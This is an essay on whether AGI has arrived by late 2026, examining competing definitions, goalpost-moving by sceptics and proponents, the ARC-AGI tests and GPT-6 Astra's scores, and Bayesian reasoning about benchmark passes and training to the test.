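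The phrase "outperform humans" in the definition doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, and the standard chosen makes a large difference. METR, a group that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Most of the tasks involve software. In late 2025, METR estimated this length for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes if the model has to succeed half the time, and 27 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. An employer who wants the higher rate can therefore give the model tasks only about a tenth as long. Newer models can do longer tasks, but that doesn't settle which success rate the definition requires.

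Here are four precisifications and how the systems of late 2026 do on each.

| Precisification | Do late-2026 systems meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| On most office tasks that take a few hours, and that a person sets and checks, the system does at least as well as a typical professional | Probably |
| The same, but so reliably that nobody needs to check | Doubtful; Opus 5 invents answers more often than its predecessor did |
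| One system does most office jobs better than people do for months, with little supervision | No good evidence that they do; the AI-managed shop in San Francisco lost money |
| Machines do most paid work of every kind better than people do | No; robots are still far behind |

The first reading is the most generous, and it stretches the Charter's wording. A person who sets and checks every task supplies much of the autonomy that the definition requires. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took the new Charter to mean machines "smarter than people", which is a much higher standard than good office work under supervision.

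### Dean Ball and Ajeya Cotra on Claude Opus 4.5

At the turn of 2026, Ball said that Opus 4.5 met the Charter definition, while Cotra, applying the same definition in Planned Obsolescence, said that it didn't, citing the model's failure to run a vending machine at a profit.

As a counterexample, the vending machine is weaker than it looks. It would be enough to refute the claim that a model can do every task, but the Charter requires only *most* valuable work, and a system could meet that while being hopeless with vending machines. (Cotra also quotes Wikipedia's definition, which requires "virtually all cognitive tasks". Her example works better against that.)

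She attributes the failure to weak on-the-job learning and long-term memory, and this explanation is a better argument than the failure itself. Most jobs need both, so a model with this weakness could outperform people at most short tasks but not at most work. She accepts that agents surpass human experts on one-shot tasks, so she and Ball may have disagreed less about what Opus 4.5 could do than about whether "work" means a collection of tasks or a job that someone holds for months.

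Other people who announced AGI at that time also used a looser definition. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes a consensus among technology commentators on X in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, after improvements to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. By AGI they meant programs that can "match or exceed human capabilities at most economically valuable tasks". This resembles the Charter's definition, but with three changes that each make it easier to meet: "outperform" has become "match or exceed", "work" has become "tasks", and "highly autonomous" has been dropped.

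Todd says that for a system to meet OpenAI's definition, an employer would have to prefer an AI to a person "for almost any job", and he concludes that existing AI clearly falls short. His conclusion may well be right for early 2026, but "almost any" is a much stricter standard than the definition's "most".

### When would machines do everything?

Experts' forecasts also depend on small differences in wording. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 covered two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour is reached when they can do the same for every *occupation*. The median forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

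This seems inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, partly explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the questionnaire told researchers to consider what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt. The researchers probably pictured something harder when they read "occupation", such as a surgeon's whole career instead of a list of procedures.

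Both medians were earlier than in the previous survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The 69-year gap between the two wordings is about five times as large as the shift in the median for tasks over a year that included the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues add that presenting the *same* definition differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

The dates are mainly of historical interest, although Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that this was still the most recent large survey of experts. The result supports part of the sceptics' reply, because AI researchers clearly didn't share one picture of human-level AI. It doesn't support the claim that no machine could meet the definitions. Both wordings set a very high standard, and a machine that met it would be easy to recognise.

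### Vague words still have clear cases

The Charter's definition could be met even if it was vague, because a vague term can still have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are plainly bald and others are not. Likewise, Deep Blue was plainly not AGI, while a machine that did every paid job better and more cheaply than people, without their help, would satisfy the Charter under any reasonable reading.

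Supervaluationism, a standard account of vagueness, makes this more exact. It holds that a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. By this account, "Deep Blue is AGI" is false. If all four readings in the table above are reasonable, "GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's definition" is neither true nor false. But the first reading is strained, and without it the case for Astra looks fairly weak.

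Sceptics who argue that a definition is too vague for anyone to say that a machine meets it can't then use that definition to say that the machine doesn't. Majumdar (2026) accepts this consequence in *The Relativity of AGI*, holding that claims of AGI "are not false but undefined" until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. A sceptic who agrees should say "that isn't a clear question", as Toner does, rather than "AGI isn't here".

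Majumdar supports this with a proof that small changes in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. If the pass mark is success on 90 percent of tasks and a system scores exactly 90, replacing a random 1 percent of the tasks with ones it can't do lowers its score to 89.1, and it fails. But this is a problem only near the pass mark. A system that scores 99 percent would still pass, so there are clear cases.

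Milan, in *agi considered harmful*, noticed that people now say as a talking point that AGI isn't well specified and then go on to discuss when it will arrive. They can honestly do both if they give a date for a particular reading of the term, but otherwise their forecast is as unclear as the term itself.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a region whose exact borders matter only once a traveller gets close. Someone flying from Tokyo to the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the Alps begin. This explains why researchers could sensibly leave the definition loose in 2007, and why a sceptic who asks for a sharper one today isn't necessarily being evasive. But if a system clearly met any reasonable definition of AGI, sceptics couldn't reject the label just because the exact threshold was still disputed.

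Some of the best-known sceptics deny that earlier definitions were too vague to be met. Marcus writes that the definition of AGI "is reasonably clear — and has been reasonably clear — for a long time." His own version requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He reports that Goertzel and Legg both approved it in 2023, and that Peter Voss, who probably came up with the term independently, was also happy with it. He also thinks it fits the definition in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

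Marcus has shown that several early users of the term had a similar idea in mind, which counts against the view that "AGI" meant nothing in particular. But people can agree on a definition's wording and still disagree about which systems meet it. "Comparable" leaves open how many errors are too many, and "human intelligence" could mean an average adult's or an expert's. A better test of clarity would be whether well-informed people, given the definition, agree about a difficult case such as Astra. Judging by the claims that AGI has arrived, they probably wouldn't agree.

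Forrester published a definition of AGI and, 13 months later, announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra had met it. It chose this over extending the definition, a practice it accuses the industry of. The standard was low. On collaboration, for example, Forrester required only that a system clarify its goals by talking to the user, and it admits that Astra loses what it learns during a run when the run ends. Few sceptics would accept this definition, but the case shows that a definition can be exact enough for its own author to apply later.

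The vagueness reply works for people who accepted the Charter's definition without saying how they read it, and who now point out that Astra meets it on some readings but not others. They haven't moved the goalposts, because Astra hasn't clearly met the definition as stated. The reply works less well for someone who once read the definition loosely and switched to a strict reading only after a machine had met the loose one. It will fail for everyone once a machine meets the definition on every reasonable reading.

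### Later attempts at a sharper definition

The Levels of AGI scheme from Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold for AGI with several levels. It rates a system "competent" if it performs at the level of the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a table based on the scheme, which lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI and virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved.

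The scheme defines performance by percentile but requires only a "wide range" of non-physical tasks, which is no clearer than Legg and Hutter's informal wording. It also compares the machine with people who have the relevant skill, such as translators for translation and accountants for accounts. No single person is as good as the median professional in most fields, so a competent AGI would already have a wider range of skills than any human.

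Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to end this sort of argument, complaining that AGI had become "a constantly moving goalpost". *A Definition of AGI* defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of mental testing. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

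| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

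The scheme leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. It is a list of abilities to test, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a newer model with the best tests available. The project's website lists no scores for models after GPT-5. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would score higher, especially on memory, but still below 100 percent.

The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows that the biggest gap is in storing new memories, the same weakness that Cotra identified in Opus 4.5. The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so a strength can make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this. A simple alternative is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. GPT-5 would then get 0 percent, because of its zero for storing memories.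 If it had earned a single point there, it would get 49 percent. Both methods are exact, but they give very different impressions of how far away AGI was in 2025.

The pass mark of 100 percent is questionable too. A deaf professor would lose points for auditory processing, though nobody would deny that she has general intelligence, so a perfect score can't be necessary for it. Todd doubts that a perfect score is sufficient either, because some important abilities are hard to test.

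Gary Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors. His own definition has no threshold, but as a co-author he endorsed a score at which a machine would count as AGI. If a machine scores 100 percent and he still denies that it is AGI, his critics will have much better evidence against him than they have now.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed another list of ten abilities. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Hendrycks and colleagues count speed for a tenth of the total, but this list leaves it out because speed also depends on hardware and networks. Machines and people would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This is a less demanding comparison than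 DeepMind's earlier one with skilled adults.

Burnell and colleagues show profiles of three imaginary systems but no scores for real ones, because they think existing tests cover too little. They don't set a pass mark either. A natural one would be a score above the human median on all ten abilities, which they say would match "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each ability separately, but far fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten, so a machine that did would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was supposed to match. If the abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would do that well. If scores followed a bell curve and each pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, about one in 11 would.

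*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares how rival kinds of definition handle the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions that count task performance supported the claim. Levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, and definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions like OpenAI's gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are one careful reader's opinion. Still, the comparison shows that anyone who announces AGI by one definition should expect honest disagreement from people who use another.

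A more precise definition won't remove every borderline case. A commenter under *AGI is Here* predicts that even if people agreed on a crisp definition, a machine would fail at a few things that didn't seem very important, and people would be tempted to call it "mostly AGI".

### Proposals to drop the term

One response to the multiplying definitions is to stop using the term. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning materials released. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she calls general intelligence an outmoded concept "that does not refer to anything real" and says that richer scientific ideas can explain anything it was used to explain.

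Chemists had a good reason to drop phlogiston from their theory, because oxygen explained burning better. But most people who say "AGI" are trying to say what machines will be able to do and what will happen to jobs, rather than explain how minds work. They can do this even if general intelligence isn't one thing inside the head, just as people can call a cricketer a "good all-rounder" without assuming that the player has a single all-round faculty.

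In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal". They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among researchers with different goals, and lets them put off deciding what kind of generality they want and why. Their criticism applies as much to people who deny that AGI is here as to people who announce it.

Toner objects to "AGI" because she thinks it now misleads people. She doesn't object to vague words in general, since nobody proposes to abandon "love" or "justice". But three people can discuss AGI while one means OpenAI's model o3 with some tools, another a machine that could run civilisation, and the third a copy of the human brain, "consciousness and all". She thinks the word stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be general in an important sense but well below human level in most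 ways. Todd worries that if people apply the word too early, they may conclude that AGI changes little and be unprepared for systems that can do nearly everything a person can.

The suggested replacements are particular events, such as AI fully automating AI research. Cotra's is the arrival of a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems, one that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. This is much harder to water down than "AGI", because it requires robots that can mine quartz, make chips and maintain power stations. She still expects a period when people do some jobs and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

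## When revising a test is justified

People who say the goalposts have moved sometimes ask what you would have called today's models if you had seen them years ago. Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he would probably have called them AGI. If he is typical, many people who now deny that AGI is here are using a stricter standard than they once did, though they may have had a good reason to change it.

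### What an earlier self would have said

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 is AGI and writes, "I would be goalpost-moving if I said otherwise." He points out that researchers adopted the term to distinguish their work from narrow AI, and GPT-4 is plainly not narrow. Critics complain that it can't write a coherent series of novels, but most people can't either. Demski thinks GPT-4 does at least as well as a randomly chosen person on most tasks that can be set and completed in writing, and he suspects that in 2014 he would have accepted that as a definition of human-level AGI.

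Another commenter replied that this use of "AGI" misses people's special ability to keep making technological progress, up to and including building a superintelligence. The answer was that this distinction is important, but "transformative AI" is a better name for it. Giving the new idea a new name is a simple way to avoid the accusation of moving the goalposts, because people can change what they care about without changing what "AGI" means.

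In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he "would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work." Researchers had since overcome what he had thought were the last obstacles to AGI, such as general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning, but the models still couldn't take over most office jobs. He concluded that his old definition had been too narrow, and that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified."

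Demski defined AGI by breadth, and nothing he has learned about GPT-4 suggests that it is less broad than he thought. Patel treated certain abilities as evidence of general intelligence, not as its definition. He expected any machine with those abilities to be able to do people's jobs as well, and he was wrong.

The same distinction applies to Vinyals. A researcher who saw a fluent, knowledgeable machine for the first time years ago would naturally have assumed that it could do most other things that fluent, knowledgeable people do, so calling it AGI would have been partly a prediction about those other abilities. If the prediction failed, he can stop calling the machine AGI without changing what he means by the term. But if he would have called it AGI even after hearing about all its weaknesses, he needs another reason to deny it now.

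### Patel's revenue argument

Patel's main evidence is AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so employers would gladly spend trillions on models that could replace them. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if such models existed.

Patel thinks the models earn so little because they can't learn on the job. At a dinner he attended, a biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job includes hundreds of such small tasks. A person learns them from experience and feedback, without anyone building a training programme for each one.

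People often reply that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Patel calls this "cope". He says that skilled immigrants start work quickly, and that a model as capable as a person would be even easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes, and the employer would already know how good it was, because other copies would have done the same work elsewhere.

At the end of 2026, AI companies still don't earn trillions of dollars a year, so by Patel's test AGI still hasn't arrived. Even very fast growth wouldn't change that soon. Revenue of $100 billion a year would be only 1 percent of $10 trillion. Patel expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, and he expected to say then that AGI still hadn't arrived.

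But low revenue is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, for two reasons from his own essay. He expects fierce competition among AI companies, and competition lowers prices. If a model did the work of an employee who earns $80,000 a year and competition pushed its price down to $800, it could replace every such employee while earning 1 percent of their wages. He also argues that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so a model that matches the median person will earn less than one might expect. Such a model could meet several definitions of AGI and still bring in little money.

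Patel also gives a more direct test, which is whether AI can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Revenue is a proxy for this and could prove as misleading as the abilities he trusted in 2020.

### How much a pass should change your mind

Bayes' rule can show when it makes sense to give a test less weight. Suppose you think a new system has a 10 percent chance of being AGI, and you are sure that every AGI would pass a certain test. The larger the share of non-AGI systems that would also pass, the less a pass should raise your estimate.

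If 100 of 1,000 systems like this one are AGI, and all 100 pass the test along with 5 percent of the other 900, then 145 systems pass, including 45 that are not AGI. A system that passes therefore has a 100 in 145 chance, or 69 percent, of being AGI.

| Share of non-AGI systems that pass | AGIs that pass | Non-AGI systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
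| 5% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 50% | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 95% | 100 | 855 | 10% |

A sceptic whose estimate drops from 69 percent to 18 percent still defines AGI the same way, but has learned, as people did with chess, that it is easier than they thought for a machine to pass the test without being AGI.

To find out which row is right, the sceptic needs evidence separate from the test result, such as Patel's observation that the models haven't taken over office work. It would be circular to argue that the test must be easy because this system passed it and obviously isn't AGI, since whether the system is AGI is the question.

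The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly businesses would adopt a real AGI. Suppose you think there is a 69 percent chance that a system is AGI, and that 95 percent of non-AGI systems would replace hardly anyone in their first few years. You then find that this system has replaced hardly anyone in that time. If only 20 percent of AGIs would do so poorly, the chance that this one is AGI falls to 32 percent. If adoption is so slow that 80 percent of AGIs would, it falls only to 65 percent. So Patel's case for revising his old test depends heavily on whether he is right that slow adoption is a poor excuse.

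### Training for the test

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, which is much the same idea as Campbell's law. In the example above, training for the test increases the number of false passes.

Suppose 5 percent of non-AGI systems would pass without special preparation, but 95 percent would pass after training on the test's questions or on thousands of similar ones. If half of all companies train their systems this way, 50 percent of non-AGI systems pass, and a system that passes has only an 18 percent chance of being AGI. That chance goes back up to 69 percent if you know the company didn't train its system this way, and falls to about 10 percent, hardly more than you started with, if you know it did.

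Although people also cram for exams, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI companies optimise their models against known tests, which creates a feedback loop that psychologists don't face when they test people. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that companies have spent billions of dollars paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and model answers for precisely the abilities that the benchmarks measure.

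Suspicion alone isn't a good reason to dismiss a score, because researchers can test the suspicion. The company Scale wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and gave them to several models. In a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel told the AI researcher François Chollet that some models did much worse on the new questions, but the leading Claude and GPT models did just as well as on the originals.

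New questions of the same type can reveal that a model has memorised answers. They are less useful if the model has trained on that type of question, a problem Chollet has been trying to solve since 2019.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, together with a paper arguing that intelligence is how efficiently someone or something learns new skills. On this view, a program that plays excellent Go after millions of practice games is very skilled but may have little intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what an object is.

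Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has replaced the puzzles twice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the third version, describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target".

| Version | What the solver does | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
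| 1 (2019) | Finds a simple rule; takes a person about 30 seconds | About 20% for the best entry in a 2020 contest | 75.7% and 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| 2 (March 2025) | Finds and combines several rules; takes a person about 300 seconds | About 3% for o3 | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest |
| 3 (March 2026) | Learns an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% for the best model | 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

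o3's higher score on the first version of ARC-AGI required far more computing than its lower one. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cites the 3 percent score on the second version as evidence that AGI isn't close. That score came from the o3 model that OpenAI later released.

Six months before o3's first results, Patel asked Chollet whether a model scoring 80 percent within a year would mean we were on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, but he wanted the model to do it without training on material designed to anticipate the test. Later in the interview he said that even such a solution wouldn't necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be a huge milestone.

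Someone who saw only a short clip of the interview, titled *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* (2024), could reasonably think that Chollet had promised to accept 80 percent as AGI, but the whole interview doesn't support that reading. Patel's question ends with "then AGI" in the clip, whereas the edited transcript has "Are we then on track for AGI?"

When o3 scored above 80 percent on ARC that December, Chollet therefore needed to concede at most that AI might be on track toward AGI. Even this is debatable, because OpenAI had trained o3 on some of ARC's public practice puzzles. His foundation has largely conceded the point, crediting OpenAI's o1 and o3 with the first signs of "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

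It also says that language models without o3's extra reasoning step still do badly on the first version of the test. Chollet had made this distinction in advance, so he didn't invent it to rescue his doubts about language models. When Patel suggested that developers could easily add this sort of adaptation to a large model, Chollet replied, "It is everything."

He had also explained in the same interview that he wanted a second version because some of the original puzzles were too similar to one another and others might resemble material online. These would have been good reasons to replace the puzzles even if o3 had failed.

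The third version responds to evidence that ARC material had entered models' training data. ARC's files use numbers for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, the model used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show that Google was targeting the test, since many of the puzzles are public and the foundation says the overlap may have been accidental.

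A company that wanted to target the test could ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, the model would have trained on something similar to almost everything in the test. Keeping the real puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they resemble the public ones, so the test's third version uses secret games that are deliberately different from its public ones.

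### Astra's two scores

Each game in the third version appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, and has to work out both the rules and the aim. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers never mentioned AI to the participants. The human score of 100 percent in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all.

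The score depends on how many moves a machine needs compared with a fairly typical successful player. The foundation divides the player's number of moves by the machine's and squares the result. A machine that takes 20 moves where the player took 10 gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two setups. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The score was 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. Astra's lead over the median person on 96 percent of levels comes from this second setup.

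ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard setup. The second setup seems a fairer comparison, though, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. It also differs from the help the foundation had warned about, which was software designed for these particular games, because remembering one's own reasoning is useful for almost any task. In one early trial, a hand-built tool raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

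At launch, the foundation intended to publish official scores without any such software. It now publishes both scores, so this revision made the test easier for machines. That is some evidence of good faith, because an organisation that just wanted to put off declaring that AGI had arrived would have published only the 62.7 percent.

### What ARC Prize said a pass would mean

The foundation's statements before Astra don't all agree. ARC Prize's 2025 preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, said people could declare AGI once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans." But Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, described the test only as a necessary condition. "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI," he says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

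After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that the model had "matched and surpassed human parity" by the test's own measure, but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Donkers had said so, but neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper includes this warning. The paper says only that a system beats the test when it matches human efficiency on games it hasn't seen.

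On Hacker News, intenex argued that a system is effectively AGI if it passes the most famous test of progress towards AGI after the test's designers have repeatedly made it harder. Someone who had read only the preview page could reasonably agree.

The foundation has a reasonable basis for refusing to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and these games are a small sample of such skills. They have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas starting a business or raising a child has neither. But the designers knew this in 2025, when the preview page called the test the first to measure "human-like intelligence in AI", so the foundation's advertising is harder to defend than its refusal.

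(The AGI Society lists some less impressive results for Astra, such as 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Without human scores for the same tasks, it is hard to say whether these count against it.)

### Four conditions for a fair revision

These cases suggest four conditions that separate correcting a test from evading its result:

1. The reason for the change is something other than the pass, and the person would have accepted it as a good reason beforehand.
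2. The person admits that the machine passed and says what they got wrong.
3. They state the new test, and what they would conclude from a pass, before they know how the next machines will do.
4. Ordinary people can meet the new standard, unless the person had always asked for more than that.

Patel meets the second condition, since he says critics are often right to accuse people like him of moving the goalposts. He probably meets the first as well. In 2020 he expected a machine like Gemini 3 to do people's jobs, so he would surely have agreed then that its failure to do them counted against his test. We have only his memory of what he thought in 2020, but he has no obvious motive to invent a mistake.

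The third condition is harder for him to meet. He names a target, the automation of 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, but he also predicts that in 2030 he will say, "We also need X, Y, and Z thing". Adding these requirements wouldn't move the goalposts as long as the 95 percent stays fixed, because X, Y and Z would be newly discovered obstacles to the same target. He is also careful not to promise that learning on the job will be enough. Someone can't honestly call a test sufficient if they already expect to reject it after a machine passes.

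His target does badly on the fourth condition, since no person can do 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. But ordinary people have the ability he thinks is missing. He could instead ask for a system that can learn any one of those jobs about as quickly as a new employee.

ARC Prize meets the first two conditions well. Chollet described the first version's flaws before o3's success, and the evidence about Gemini's training is separate from its score. The foundation has also admitted that Astra disproved its prediction that machines would keep needing many more moves than people even when they could solve the games. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested".

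Its record on the third condition is mixed. On the day the third version came out, Knoop said that new versions would follow every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). So a fourth version won't be a reaction to Astra. But a schedule for new tests doesn't establish what passing them would mean.

The fourth condition may soon become a problem. All three versions used tasks that untrained members of the public could do. For the next one, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves itself. Hardly anyone can do AI research, so a machine that failed a test of it might still have every ability an ordinary person has. Such a test could be very useful for predicting what AI will do next, but not for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

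People could make a similar mistake about the cost of Astra's run. The run, which scored 99.9 percent, cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game, compared with a basic fee of about $13 a game for each human player. The technical paper mentions computing as a resource that an intelligent system might save, but deliberately counts only moves. ARC Prize reports the costs without using them to deny that Astra matched people. A critic who does use them that way is adding a condition, and should explain why cost matters to intelligence when a high salary doesn't make a brilliant employee less intelligent.

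### Whether revision can go on forever

The four conditions don't limit how often someone can revise a test. A sceptic could meet all of them with every revision and never concede, which looks a lot like the endless retreat that Chen and colleagues complain about.

Bayes' rule gives part of the answer, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose again that a system starts with a 10 percent chance of being AGI, and that half of all non-AGI systems would pass any given test. One pass raises the chance to only 18 percent, but passes on four such tests raise it to 64 percent. A sceptic who dismisses each test in turn as too easy may underestimate the combined evidence from all four.

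This works only if the tests are independent. If one method of training gets a system through all four, the second, third and fourth passes add very little evidence. Doing well on four sets of grid puzzles is much weaker evidence than doing well on one set of puzzles, an unfamiliar game, a month in an office and a conversation with an expert.

Repeated corrections should also make people more modest. Someone who has wrongly claimed that only an AGI could pass each of three different tests should assume that their fourth test will produce more false passes than they expect.

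Sceptics can also say in advance when they would stop revising their tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI suggests how. Nobody can test a machine on every skill that people can learn, but designers can keep looking for one that ordinary people pick up quickly and the best machine doesn't. If capable designers searched for a year and found none, it would be hard to keep denying that the machine was AGI by that definition. The foundation would have little basis for objecting, because it has already said that there is no AGI while the gap in learning between people and machines remains, and that people can declare AGI once a machine closes it.

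The search will probably still turn up new tests. People who completed one of the third version's games typically took about eight minutes, whereas Patel is asking for skills that an employee builds up over months. A game that lasted several weeks and required players to remember and build on what they had learned in earlier sessions would test the ability he thinks is missing, and ordinary people could still play it.

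## The opposite accusation, that companies lowered the bar

Sceptics also accuse those who say AGI has arrived of moving the goalposts, by weakening the definition so that existing systems meet it. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, Marcus and Ernest Davis called their essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting."

They complained mainly that the essay counted breadth and neglected reliability. The models of 2023 couldn't multiply five-digit numbers or reliably follow the rules of chess, so they hardly qualified as AGI by what the two called the "classical criteria." They asked Shane Legg on X whether he accepted the essay's argument. By their account, he answered diplomatically but agreed that the essay had lowered the bar.

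Legg's opinion matters because he suggested the name "AGI". But in the same year he complained that others were setting the bar too high. The two complaints are consistent because his own standard, which compared a machine with a typical person, was stricter than the essay's and looser than one that required genius.

Marcus's criteria are hardly "classical", since he wrote them in 2022 for his proposed bet with Elon Musk. The older definition in Goertzel's 2007 book doesn't mention human-level reliability. So Marcus and Davis showed that the essay's standard was lower than theirs, but not that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had ever held a higher one.

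They also rejected the essay's argument from breadth, pointing out that graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good for training neural networks, but nobody calls a graphics chip AGI. This comparison is weak, because someone has to write a new program for each new use of the chip, whereas a user can describe a new task to a language model. Marcus and Davis had a better answer to the claim that the models already had "the most important parts" of AGI: "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route."

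### When lowering a standard counts

The four conditions for catching a sceptic moving the goalposts also work in reverse. Someone who announces AGI has moved them if:

1. They had accepted some criterion as necessary for AGI.
2. No system has met it as they stated it.
3. They announce AGI anyway, by an easier criterion or by none.
4. Nothing except the wish to announce it explains the change.

A carmaker lowers the bar if it promises a "self-driving car" that needs nobody at the wheel, then gives the same name to a car that needs a driver. If it had never said what "self-driving" meant, customers could complain that the name was misleading, but not that the company had changed its standard.

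Nobody has produced an earlier, stricter definition from Agüera y Arcas or Norvig, so the charge against their essay fails on the first condition. Agüera y Arcas seems to have lowered his standard since then. In the essay, he and Norvig credited the models of 2023 with crossing a threshold that previous generations of AI "never managed", but he now dates AGI to about 2019 and told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." However, he already believed in 2023 that AGI had arrived, so he didn't need a lower standard to say so.

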